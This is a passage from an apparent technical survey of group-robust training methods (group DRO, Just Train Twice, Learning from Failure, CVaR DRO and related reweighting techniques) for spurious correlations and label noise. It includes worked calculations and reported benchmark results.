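In practice each step uses a batch of examples. If the batch includes every group, the algorithm can update all the weights at once, as in Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*. Take four groups with equal weights, losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 1.5, and a step size of 1. The fourth group's new weight is

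$$q_4 = \frac{0.25\, e^{1.5}}{0.25\, e^{1.5} + 3 \times 0.25\, e^{0.1}} = \frac{4.48}{4.48 + 3.32} \approx 0.57,$$

and each of the others falls from 0.25 to 0.14. (If the step samples only the fourth group and updates no other weight, the result is 0.60.) Should the losses stay the same, the fourth group's weight reaches 0.85 after a second step and 0.96 after a third. Only the differences between losses matter here, since adding the same amount to all four would leave the weights unchanged. Once training has brought the fourth group's loss below the others, its weight starts to fall.

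A step size of 1 is large. With a step size of 0.01, the same losses would move the weight only from 0.25 to 0.253. Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021) tried step sizes from 0.001 to 1 when tuning the method in *Focus on the Common Good*.

For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the algorithm approaches the best possible worst-group loss. After $T$ steps, the average of all the parameter values visited has an expected error of at most

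$$\frac{2m}{\sqrt{T}}\,\sqrt{10\,(R^2 G^2 + M^2 \log m)},$$

where $R$, $G$ and $M$ are upper limits on the size of the parameters, the gradients and the loss. Halving this bound takes four times as many steps, and the bound grows with the number of groups. Deep networks have non-convex losses, so the proof does not cover them. The extra computation is small, adding less than 5% to the running time of SGD.

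### The need for regularisation

A network with zero loss on every training example is optimal for both ERM and group DRO, just as it is with fixed weights. Sagawa and colleagues tested the practical effect of this by fine-tuning standard pretrained networks with each objective. They used ResNet50, an image classifier, for Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT, a language model, for MultiNLI.

They compared three training regimes. The standard one used the usual small L2 penalty of 0.0001 on the image networks and ran for 300 epochs on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA and 20 on MultiNLI. The second raised the penalty to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. The third kept the standard settings but stopped after one epoch on the image sets and three on MultiNLI. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

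| Regime | Dataset | ERM, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 100.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 76.9 |
| | CelebA | 99.9 | 41.1 | 100.0 | 41.1 |
| | MultiNLI | 99.9 | 65.7 | 99.0 | 66.4 |
| Strong L2 penalty | Waterbirds | 35.7 | 21.3 | 97.5 | 84.6 |
| | CelebA | 40.4 | 37.8 | 93.4 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1 | 6.7 | 74.2 | 86.0 |
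| | CelebA | 14.2 | 25.0 | 85.1 | 88.3 |
| | MultiNLI | 78.6 | 66.0 | 83.3 | 77.7 |

Under the standard regime, group DRO gained nothing on CelebA and almost nothing on MultiNLI. It gained 17 points on Waterbirds, even though both networks fitted the training set perfectly. This is possible because two training runs that fit every training example can still arrive at different parameters.

The training columns show why regularisation matters. With a strong penalty, the image networks could no longer fit every example, so accuracy had to be lower on some groups than others. ERM fit the minority groups poorly because they barely affect the average, and its worst-group training accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 35.7%. Group DRO kept it at 97.5%. The penalty also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy within each group, so most of that advantage carried over to new images.

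Regularisation alone made the ERM networks less robust. The strong penalty lowered ERM's worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 21.3%, while its average accuracy stayed at 95.7%, so the average alone would hardly reveal the drop.

With early stopping, group DRO lowered average accuracy moderately, by between about half a point and three points relative to ERM. With the strong penalty, average accuracy was 2.3 points lower on CelebA and 0.9 points higher on Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues also tried seven penalty strengths on BERT, but none improved worst-group accuracy over using no penalty, so the MultiNLI gain comes from early stopping alone.

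### Group adjustments

Even with a strong penalty, models generalise less well on small groups than on large ones. In the penalised Waterbirds model, test accuracy was 15.4 points below training accuracy for the smallest group and 1.0 point below for the largest. Equal training losses would therefore lead to unequal test losses.

Sagawa and colleagues corrected for this by adding an estimate of the expected gap to each group's loss:

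$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \left\{ L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}.$$

The square root comes from statistical learning theory, where bounds on the gap between training and test loss usually shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The constant $C$ is tuned, and its best value on the Waterbirds validation set is 2. This makes the adjustment $2/\sqrt{56} \approx 0.27$ for waterbirds on land and $2/\sqrt{3{,}498} \approx 0.03$ for landbirds on land. For the two groups to have the same adjusted loss, the training loss on the 56 images of waterbirds on land must be about 0.23 lower than on the landbirds on land.

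On Waterbirds, the adjustment raised worst-group test accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, but average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. The gain on CelebA was smaller, from 86.7% to 87.8%, because the gaps there differed less between groups. A larger constant can overcorrect. With $C = 4$ on Waterbirds, the small groups improved while the large ones got worse.

The same adjustment would do nothing in ERM, because the added terms average to a constant that doesn't depend on $\theta$ and so don't affect which parameters are best. They matter in group DRO because they can change which group is the worst.

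### Comparison with fixed weights

Group DRO minimises a weighted loss at every step, and for convex losses, the right fixed weights would give the same result. Sagawa and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a model with the lowest worst-group loss in this convex setting also minimises the average loss for some fixed mixture of the groups.

To see what those weights look like, consider a model with one parameter $\theta$ and two groups with losses $\theta^2$ and $4(1-\theta)^2$. The larger loss is smallest where the two are equal, at $\theta = 2/3$. The weighted loss $w\theta^2 + (1-w)\,4(1-\theta)^2$ has its minimum at the same $\theta$ when its derivative there is zero, which gives $w = 2/3$. This calculation doesn't involve group sizes, so the usual weights of $1/\hat p_g$ would be right only by luck. It also requires knowing the solution $\theta = 2/3$ before finding the weights.

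For non-convex losses, suitable weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample with two equally common data points and one parameter between 0 and 1. At an intermediate setting $\theta^*$, the worse of the two losses reaches its minimum of 0.6. At each of two other settings, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, the model does very well on one point but has a loss of 1.0 on the other.

Suppose one point has a loss of 0.1 and the other a loss of 1.0 at $\theta_1$, these losses are swapped at $\theta_2$, and both points have a loss of 0.6 at $\theta^*$. With equal weights, the average loss is 0.55 at $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ and 0.6 at $\theta^*$, so minimising the average selects $\theta_1$ or $\theta_2$. Shifting weight toward one point lowers the average further at whichever of the two favours that point, while the average at $\theta^*$ remains 0.6. No fixed weights select $\theta^*$,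 but group DRO does, because the worst loss there is 0.6, compared with 1.0 at $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. This could not happen with convex losses, because each point's loss halfway between $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ would be at most 0.55, the mean of its losses at the two ends.

Sagawa and colleagues also compared the methods directly, searching over penalty strengths, stopping times and group adjustments. The fixed-weight baseline resampled the data so that all groups had equal shares. The table shows worst-group test accuracy, with standard deviations in brackets.

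| Dataset | ERM | Equal group sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% (1.9) | 88.0% (1.3) | 91.4% (1.1) |
| CelebA | 47.8% (3.7) | 83.3% (2.8) | 88.9% (2.3) |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% (1.6) | 64.8% (1.6) | 77.7% (1.4) |

The drawback of equal sampling is clearest on MultiNLI, where the model sees each pair in the smallest group, entailments with a negation word, about 23 times as often as in ordinary training. This seems to have overemphasised that group at the expense of the others. Group DRO can lower a small group's weight once the model does well on it, whereas a weight based on group size stays high throughout training.

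Group DRO's advantage on the image sets is less certain. In Piratla and colleagues' own comparison, training with fixed weights that are larger for smaller groups reached 86.9% on Waterbirds, compared with 85.0% for group DRO. On CelebA, group DRO did better, with 86.1% compared with 84.3%.

### Groups with different amounts of noise

A group can have a high loss because training has given it too little weight, or because no model could predict its labels well. Group DRO raises the group's weight in both cases, but the extra training helps only in the first.

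Piratla and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a linear classifier and three groups of 450, 450 and 100 examples. The correct rule was the same in all three, but they flipped 20% of the training labels in the first group. The classifier couldn't fit the wrong labels, so the loss on this group stayed the highest and group DRO trained on it alone. The worst group's test loss was 0.35 under group DRO and 0.25 under their alternative, common gradient descent, which favours the groups whose gradient steps most reduce the average loss over all groups.

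Very small groups caused a related problem. In another simulation, three groups of 499, 499 and 2 examples followed slightly different rules, and the second group's rule was the best compromise. Group DRO gave half its weight to the first group and half to the third, so half of the training signal came from two examples. Its worst-group test loss was 0.77, compared with 0.59 for Common Gradient Descent.

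Piratla and colleagues also tested group DRO on datasets from WILDS, where it did worse than ERM in four of five evaluations. These results are weaker evidence against group DRO than they seem, because three of those four evaluations used hospitals, countries or time periods absent from training, and group DRO's objective covers only mixtures of the training groups. Most of the differences were also small compared with the variation between runs. On CivilComments, the fifth evaluation and the one with a known spurious correlation, group DRO scored 70.0% and ERM 56.0%.

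One remedy is to compare each group with the best loss achievable on it, $L_g^*$, and to minimise the largest excess:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \big(L_g(\theta) - L_g^*\big).$$

Suppose one group has a loss of 0.60 when the best possible is 0.55, and another has a loss of 0.40 when the best possible is 0.10. Group DRO concentrates on the first group because its loss is higher, even though that loss can fall by only 0.05. The excess-loss version concentrates on the second, where the loss can fall by 0.30.

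Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, call this excess the regret. In their example with one noise-free distribution and one noisy one, optimizing the standard robust objective gives a model with a worst-case regret of 0.21, although another model has only 0.03. In simulations from *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024), the group DRO solution likewise moves toward the noisier groups as the difference in noise grows. Agarwal and Zhang add that neither objective is better in every case, because the loss is sometimes what matters, and a model with low regret everywhere can still have a high loss on some distribution.

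The excess-loss version also requires an estimate of $L_g^*$. Konti and colleagues estimate it by training a separate model on each group and measuring its loss on held-out data. They work with medical records in which patients have had different tests, so some groups are harder to predict because less information is available.

Konti and colleagues' method did well on a US health survey that they had divided into groups with different achievable losses. Its largest excess loss was 0.278, against 0.299 to 0.373 for the competing methods, although it also had other new components. It did worse than its competitors on data from four hospitals when no two hospitals shared a feature. Konti and colleagues suspect the cause was unreliable estimates for the smallest hospitals. Their allowance for statistical error cut the estimated best loss from 0.237 to 0.027 for a hospital with 123 patients,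 and minority groups are often smaller than that.

On Waterbirds and similar benchmarks, subtracting the best achievable loss would change nothing. Each group combines one label with one attribute, so a model that always outputs that label has almost no loss on the group, and $L_g^*$ is zero. Group DRO would therefore still give weight to wrong labels in a minority group. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) corrected the labels of three land species that Waterbirds classes as waterbirds. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose from 90.6% to 94.1%, though part of the gain may come from a cleaner test set.

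If only a few groups are hopelessly hard, a designer can limit how much weight they receive. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2022) covers several ways to do this in one framework. One approach is to minimise the average loss of the worst $k$ groups. For losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 1.5, this average is 1.5 with $k = 1$, which is ordinary group DRO, and 0.8 with $k = 2$.

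### Missing and imperfect group labels

Group DRO needs group labels on all the training data. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared group DRO with four other correction methods on small image datasets with very strong spurious correlations. They tested the methods that need group labels once with the true labels and once with labels from an automated tool that clusters images by the regions that influenced the classifier's decision. The tool performed poorly when the features were complex or the minority group was very small. They conclude that the dependence on group labels makes many correction methods harder to use in practice.

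The labels don't have to be perfect, however. Sagawa and colleagues repeated their CelebA experiment, replacing gender with a closely related attribute, whether the person wears lipstick, and four distractors (eyeglasses, smiling, a double chin and an oval face). With hair colour, these attributes made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training with the correct groups and 37.8% with ERM. The result depends on having a good stand-in for the spurious attribute. If every recorded attribute were unrelated to gender, the gender gap would be spread evenly over all the groups, so none would stand out.

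When group labels are uncertain, the algorithm can use group probabilities instead. In Ghosal and Li's *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023), an image with an 80% chance of showing land contributes 0.8 of its loss to the land group and 0.2 to the water group. The sum of a group's probabilities over all examples replaces the group size $n_g$ in the adjustment $C/\sqrt{n_g}$.

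A more cautious approach assumes only a limit on how often the group labels are wrong. *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (2020) applies it to fairness constraints, such as a maximum error rate for each group. If at most a fraction $\gamma$ of a group's members have the wrong group label, the distributions of the true group and the labeled group differ by at most $\gamma$ in total variation, which is the largest difference between their probabilities for any event. A model that satisfies the constraint for every distribution within this distance of the labeled group's also satisfies it for the true group. This requirement becomes harder to meet as $\gamma$ grows.

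### Shifts inside a group

Group DRO protects against changes in group proportions but assumes that the distribution within each group stays the same. A handful of training images may represent a minority group poorly, so Jo, Kim and Chae enlarge the uncertainty set to let the distribution within each group change too. Their hierarchical set contains every mixture $\sum_g q_g Q_g$ in which each $Q_g$ lies within a distance $\epsilon_g$ of the training distribution of group $g$.

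A form of the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far examples must move to turn one distribution into another, determines which distributions are in the set. No example may move further than $\epsilon_g$ or change its label. Examples move in the network's last internal representation, because a small change there is more likely to correspond to a meaningful change in the image than a small change in the pixels. Other common distances would only allow new weights on the existing images, so the set could never include a kind of bird missing from the training data.

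The permitted distance depends on the size of the group:

$$\epsilon_g = \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{n_g}}.$$

For waterbirds on land it is nearly eight times as large as for landbirds on land. Jo, Kim and Chae replace the full problem with an upper bound that is easier to minimise:

$$\min_\theta \max_q \sum_g q_g\, \mathbb{E}_{P_g}\Big[\max_{\|z' - z(x)\| \le \epsilon_g} \ell\big(\theta; z', y\big)\Big],$$

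where $P_g$ is the distribution of group $g$, $z(x)$ is the internal representation of image $x$, and $z'$ is a shifted version of it. Training adds one operation to the group DRO loop. After sampling an example, the algorithm moves its representation in the direction that raises the loss and pulls it back if it has gone further than $\epsilon_g$. The group's weight and the model's parameters then change according to the loss at the shifted point. To a first approximation, this adds a penalty of $\epsilon_g$ times the size of the loss gradient at $z(x)$, so it discourages predictions that small changes could overturn.

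To test the method, Jo, Kim and Chae changed the minority groups of existing datasets between training and testing. In their version of Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl in training and all seabirds in testing. In CelebA, the blond men had no glasses in training and wore glasses in testing. To choose $\epsilon$ without the shifted test data, they held out the most unusual training examples of each group.

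| Worst-group test accuracy | Group DRO | Hierarchical set |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, corrected labels | 94.1% | 95.1% |
| Waterbirds, shifted minority | 91.7% | 93.7% |
| CelebA, original | 89.3% | 90.4% |
| CelebA, shifted minority | 59.8% | 72.1% |

Group DRO's accuracy fell only a few points when the species changed, but almost 30 when glasses were added. Using the hierarchical set recovered about 12 of those points, but accuracy was still 18 points lower than on the original data. Wasserstein robustness without groups, which uses one distance for the whole dataset, did much worse than the hierarchical method on both shifted image sets. The group weights were therefore still needed when the method also allowed for changes within groups.

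### Group DRO for preference learning

The online algorithm needs only a loss for each group, so it also works outside classification. A later section covers its use over groups of prompts in reinforcement learning. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) applies it to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better. The loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, as in logistic classification, where the margin $m$ measures how much training has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

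The method guards against three kinds of change. Each group's weight rises exponentially with its loss, as in group DRO, but the weights can move only a limited distance from the training proportions. Within each group, the algorithm shifts each prompt's internal representation in the direction that raises the loss, much as the hierarchical method does with images. Finally, it allows for up to a fraction $\rho$ of the preference labels being reversed.

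The third part has a simple form. Reversing a label changes the loss from $\log(1+e^{-m})$ to $\log(1+e^{m})$, a difference of exactly $m$. The worst case for a pair with a positive margin is therefore

$$\log(1+e^{-m}) + \rho\, m.$$

For $\rho$ between 0 and 0.5, this loss is smallest at $m = \log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$. With $\rho = 0.05$, the best margin is about 2.9, whereas under ordinary DPO a larger margin always lowers the loss. The extra term discourages high confidence in preferences that may be wrong.

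Jian and Yang trained two small language models on preferences built from a dataset of emotional text, which they divided into six groups by clustering. They then changed the group proportions at test time and measured how often each model favoured the preferred response. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the accuracies on the worst group were:

- 76.2% with ordinary DPO
- 76.8% with the group weights alone
- 80.4% with the prompt shifts alone
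- 81.7% with all three parts

Adding only the group weights left the other model, LLaMA-3.2-1B, at 83.4%. Most of the improvement on Qwen came from the prompt shifts, even though the test changed the group proportions. The groups were clusters of similar text rather than cases where a known correlation breaks, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well group DRO would remove a spurious correlation from preference data.

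## Upweighting the examples a first model gets wrong

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. Another approach uses a first model's mistakes to find the minority groups without those labels. A briefly trained network that relies on the background misclassifies birds on the wrong background, and a second network can train with extra weight on those images. In tests on four datasets, this closed three quarters of the gap between ERM and group DRO. But the first model also misclassifies images whose labels are wrong, and extra weight on those can ruin the second model.

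### Just Train Twice

The best-known method of this kind is Just Train Twice (JTT), which Liu and colleagues introduced. It has four steps:

1. Train a model with ERM for a small number of epochs, $T$.
2. Collect the error set $E$, which contains every training example that this model misclassifies.
3. Build a new training set in which each example in $E$ appears $\lambda$ times and every other example appears once.
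4. Train a second model on the new set with ERM.

The second model therefore minimises

$$\lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell_i(\theta) + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell_i(\theta).$$

With $\lambda = 1$, this is ordinary ERM. The designer chooses $T$ and $\lambda$ to maximize worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. A later section examines this dependence on group labels.

The first model has to stop training early because a large network eventually fits every training example, leaving almost nothing to upweight. Stopping too early also hurts, because many of the model's errors then have nothing to do with the spurious attribute. On Waterbirds, JTT worked well when the first model trained for 40 to 60 epochs and worse outside that range. The tuned settings were 60 epochs and $\lambda = 100$ on Waterbirds, one epoch and $\lambda = 50$ on CelebA, and two epochs and $\lambda = 6$ on both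 text datasets.

### Precision, recall and the upweighting factor

Recall and precision measure how well an error set identifies a minority group. Recall is the fraction of the group that the error set contains, and precision is the fraction of the error set that belongs to the group.

Suppose a training set has 10,000 examples, of which 200 (2%) belong to the minority. The first model misclassifies 600 examples, including 150 from the minority, so recall is 75% and precision is 25%. With $\lambda = 20$, the minority's share of the second training set is

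$$\frac{150 \times 20 + 50}{600 \times 20 + 9{,}400} = \frac{3{,}050}{21{,}400} \approx 14\%.$$

Changing one quantity at a time gives different shares:

- Raising $\lambda$ to 100 gives 22%.
- Doubling precision to 50%, with 150 minority examples among 300 errors, gives 19%.
- Halving recall to 37.5%, with 75 minority examples among 300 errors, gives 10%.

As $\lambda$ grows, the error set makes up almost all of the second training set, and the minority's share approaches the precision. In this example, that share can never exceed 25%.

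### Results on four datasets

The table gives worst-group test accuracy, along with the recall and precision of the error set for the group on which ERM does worst.

| Dataset | ERM | JTT | Group DRO | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% | 87.5% | 19.1% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% | 94.7% | 9.4% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% | 67.1% | 2.2% |
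| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% | 96.9% | 7.8% |

Averaged over the four datasets, JTT's worst-group accuracy was 16.2 points higher than ERM's, and its average accuracy was 4.2 points lower. JTT closed an average of 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and group DRO, ranging from 48% on MultiNLI to 95% on CivilComments.

MultiNLI had the least useful error set. Its precision was 2.2%, so no value of $\lambda$ could raise the worst group's share above 2.2%. That share was about 1% in the original data.

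The CivilComments result provides little evidence about spurious correlations. Toxic comments about each of the eight identities were about 8.5 times as common in the error set as in the training data. Because 11.3% of all training comments are toxic, an error set containing exactly the toxic comments would give a ratio of 8.8. The first model apparently labeled almost everything non-toxic, so JTT did little more than upweight the rarer class. Liu and colleagues note that balancing the two labels does about as well as group DRO on this dataset.

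### What the error set contains

The approximate counts below follow from the percentages Liu and colleagues report for Waterbirds. The last column gives each group's share of the second training set when $\lambda = 100$.

| Group | Training images | In the error set | Original share | Share in second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 4 | 73% | 13% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 136 | 22% | 48% |
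| Landbirds on water | 184 | 68 | 4% | 23% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 | 1% | 16% |

More than half of the error set comes from a majority group, waterbirds on water. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of the label "waterbird", which only 23% of the training images have.

These majority images are useful. In the original data, waterbirds appear in 2% of images with a land background and 85% of those with a water background. In the second stage, the figures are 56% and 68%, so the background predicts the label much less well. If the error set contained no waterbirds on water, waterbirds would appear in 56% of the land images but only 13% of the water images, reversing the original correlation. When Liu and colleagues removed these images from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%.

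The choice of images within each group mattered much less. Swapping every image in the error set for a random one from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy only to 86.0%. JTT seems to work mainly by changing the mixture of groups, much as group-based weights do.

### Learning from Failure

JTT uses an ordinary network, stopped early in training, as its first model. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, instead train a deliberately biased network alongside the main one. They start from the idea that a spurious attribute causes harm only if it is easier to learn than the core feature. They showed this with coloured handwritten digits, using training images in which colour matched digit 99% of the time. Networks trained to recognise the digit reached 50.3% accuracy on test images without the correlation, compared with 96.4% after training on uncorrelated data. Networks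 trained to recognise the colour reached almost 100% either way.

When the attribute is easier to learn, the loss on majority examples quickly drops to near zero, while the loss on minority examples first rises and falls only later. To exaggerate this difference, the biased network minimises the generalised cross-entropy

$$\ell_{\mathrm{GCE}} = \frac{1 - p_y^{\,q}}{q}, \qquad \nabla \ell_{\mathrm{GCE}} = p_y^{\,q}\, \nabla \ell_{\mathrm{CE}},$$

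where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the labeled class, $\ell_{\mathrm{CE}} = -\log p_y$ is the usual cross-entropy and $q$ is a constant between 0 and 1. With $q = 0.5$, an example with $p_y = 0.99$ keeps 99.5% of its usual gradient, while one with $p_y = 0.05$ keeps 22%. The network therefore learns mostly from examples that it already gets right.

The main network uses the ordinary cross-entropy, with a weight on each example:

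$$W = \frac{\ell_{\mathrm{CE}}^{\text{biased}}}{\ell_{\mathrm{CE}}^{\text{biased}} + \ell_{\mathrm{CE}}^{\text{main}}}.$$

For a waterbird on land, the biased network might give the correct label a probability of 0.05 and the main network 0.6. Their losses are then 3.00 and 0.51, and the example's weight is 0.85. For a waterbird on water, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.8, the weight is 0.04.

In the experiments of Nam and colleagues, Learning from Failure depended on the deliberate bias of its first network. On the coloured digits, the full method reached 74.0% accuracy on uncorrelated test images. When the first network used ordinary cross-entropy instead, accuracy was 49.9%, no better than plain ERM, because that network had also partly learned the digits. JTT avoids this problem by stopping the first model early. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, Learning from Failure had higher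 worst-group accuracy than ERM but lower than JTT on all four datasets, with 78.0% on Waterbirds, 77.2% on CelebA, 70.2% on MultiNLI and 58.8% on CivilComments.

### CVaR DRO

Another relative needs no first model. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the fraction $\alpha$ of examples with the highest losses, and CVaR DRO trains a model to minimise it. In the terms of the previous section, the uncertainty set contains every weighting that gives no single example too much weight:

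$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta) = \max_{q} \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\, \ell_i(\theta), \qquad 0 \le q_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha n}, \quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i = 1.$$

The maximizing weights are the largest permitted for the $\alpha n$ highest losses and zero for the rest. With ten examples and $\alpha = 0.2$, the maximum is the mean of the two highest losses.

This objective comes with a guarantee for groups that nobody has labeled. If every group makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data, no group can have a higher average loss than the worst fraction $\alpha$, so

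$$\max_g L_g(\theta) \le \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta).$$

The drawback is that the objective guards against high loss on every subset of that size, and most subsets don't correspond to any group of interest. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) made the method practical for large datasets. For convex losses, the number of gradient evaluations its algorithms need does not depend on the size of the training set.

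Liu and colleagues adapted this implementation for their comparison. CVaR DRO reached 75.9% on Waterbirds, 64.4% on CelebA, 68.0% on MultiNLI and 60.5% on CivilComments. Its gain over ERM was small on every dataset except CelebA.

### Fixed and recomputed error sets

JTT and CVaR DRO both upweight examples with high losses, but JTT fixes this set once, while CVaR DRO updates it at every step. To test whether this matters, Liu and colleagues changed JTT on Waterbirds to replace the error set with the second model's errors every $K$ epochs. Worst-group accuracy was 77.1% for $K = 10$, 72.1% for $K = 20$, 86.8% for $K = 30$ and 88.6% for $K = 50$, compared with 86.7% for the fixed set. They conclude that keeping the set fixed is critical, but the results show a drop only for the two most frequent update schedules.

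A likely reason is feedback between the weights and the losses. When extra weight lowers the loss on minority examples, they drop out of the highest-loss set and lose that weight to examples from other groups. The model can then drift back to relying on the spurious attribute. In Learning from Failure, by contrast, an example's weight rises as the main network fits it, because the biased network's loss on it stays high.

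Measurements of CVaR DRO during training fit this explanation. On Waterbirds, waterbirds on land made up 19% of JTT's error set but only 1% to 10% of the CVaR set, which at times contained as few as 20% of these images. On CelebA, blond men made up a slightly larger share of the CVaR set than of JTT's error set, but the CVaR set was so small that it contained only 13% of them. Liu and colleagues do not offer a theory of why the fixed set works better.

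Fixed sets reflect the first model's weaknesses, which the second model may not share. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the data using the network being trained. After a warm-up, it averages the internal representations of each class to get a prototype for that class. An example's margin is its similarity to its own class's prototype minus its similarity to the closest other prototype. The method splits the examples at the median margin, and minority examples are more common in the low-margin half. A penalty then pushes the network toward predictions that work equally well in both halves. The full method's average worst-group accuracy was 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for methods using the same group labels, although it also refits the last layer on group-balanced data, which the next section covers.

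### Mislabeled examples

The main weakness of all these methods is that an example can have a high loss because it breaks the spurious correlation, but also because it has the wrong label or is hard to recognise.

Wrong labels can damage this method by filling the error set with mislabeled examples. Suppose that 10% of the Waterbirds training labels are flipped at random and that the first model uses only the background. The model misclassifies the 216 minority images that still have correct labels and about 456 mislabeled majority images, such as a landbird on land labeled "waterbird". More than two thirds of the error set is then mislabeled.

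In this error set, the bird matches the label in only one image out of three, but the label is the opposite of the background in every image, because the first model always predicted the background and got these images wrong. Heavy upweighting therefore pushes the second model toward predicting the opposite of the background, which fails on both majority groups.

In *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*, Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) measured how label noise affects two methods that use an error set to refit only a network's last layer. RAD upweights the error set and keeps the other examples, as JTT does. SELF trains only on the highest-loss errors. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds at different rates of flipped labels, with two remedies in the last rows.

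| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SELF | 92.8% | 7.6% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| RAD | 91.2% | 79.3% | 50.7% | 19.5% |
| Selection by uncertainty | 82.8% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 81.8% |
| RAD with label correction | 90.9% | 90.7% | 89.9% | 86.9% |

SELF collapsed at a noise rate of 10%, far below the 50% at which labels would carry no information about the bird. The damage was smaller on an easier dataset of coloured digits. A loss function designed to resist label noise doesn't solve the problem because, as Stromberg and colleagues explain, the predictions of a first model unaffected by the wrong labels will still differ from them, and every mismatch puts an example in the error set.

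### Remedies that still use the first model

One response is to discard the examples with the highest losses. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) modified CVaR DRO to drop the fraction $\epsilon$ of each batch with the highest losses and concentrate on the worst of what remains. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, CVaR DRO was unstable and less accurate than ERM. It became stable and accurate after they removed 1,000 high-loss examples from the 5,049 in the training set. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels made it unstable and less accurate again, but hardly affected ERM. Dropping the highest losses can also remove the minority group, however. On Waterbirds, dropping 1% of the training set would remove 48 images, which could be nearly all of the waterbirds on land.

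Selecting examples by uncertainty ignores their labels. *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) uses the entropy of the first model's prediction, which is high when the predicted probabilities are spread evenly across classes. Suppose the model gives "landbird" a probability of 95% for a mislabeled landbird on land and 40% for a correctly labeled landbird on water. The mislabeled image has the higher loss, 3.0 compared with 0.9, but the lower entropy, 0.20 compared with 0.67. Ranking by entropy instead of loss therefore puts the minority image, the landbird on water, ahead of the mislabeled one.

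For a linear model with binary features, Oh and colleagues prove that wrong labels are more common among high-loss examples than in the whole dataset, but no more common among the most uncertain examples. *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing* (2022) reports a similar contrast in experiments. The scores from JTT and Learning from Failure mixed correctly labeled minority examples with mislabeled majority ones, while entropy separated minority from majority examples whether or not their labels were right. The method requires a first model that is not overconfident and does not memorize wrong labels. On clean Waterbirds data, the method was eight to ten points less accurate than SELF and RAD.

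Stromberg and colleagues instead correct the labels before collecting the error set. They give each example the majority label of its $k$ nearest neighbours in the network's internal representation. If 20% of labels are wrong at random and an image has 11 neighbours of its own class, the majority label is wrong only about 1% of the time. This works because the internal representations of each class form tight clusters. In these experiments, however, the network that produced the representations was trained on clean labels.

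*Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) disputes that label noise defeats selection by loss. It argues that minority examples have consistently high losses during training, while the losses on mislabeled examples are erratic, so selection repeated over many epochs favours the minority. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, upweighting the highest losses beat upweighting random examples even with 10% or 20% of labels flipped. CIFAR-10 has no recorded spurious attribute, so the experiment shows that selection by loss can work despite label noise, but not that it finds minority groups under noise.

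### Optimal-transport reweighting

Jo and colleagues' method, POTER, replaces the first model and its losses with a comparison between the training images and a reference set of correctly labeled validation images. On Waterbirds, the reference images come from the two minority groups. A network pretrained on other photographs turns every image into a list of features. Optimal transport then matches the training images to the reference images so that the total squared distance between their features is as small as possible. Only images with the same label can match. Otherwise, a landbird on water could match a waterbird on water because they share a background.

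The calculation also gives each training image $i$ a score $f_i$, which measures how much the total cost would rise if that image had more weight. A low score means that the image resembles the reference set. The weights are

$$w_i = \frac{e^{-f_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-f_j/\tau}},$$

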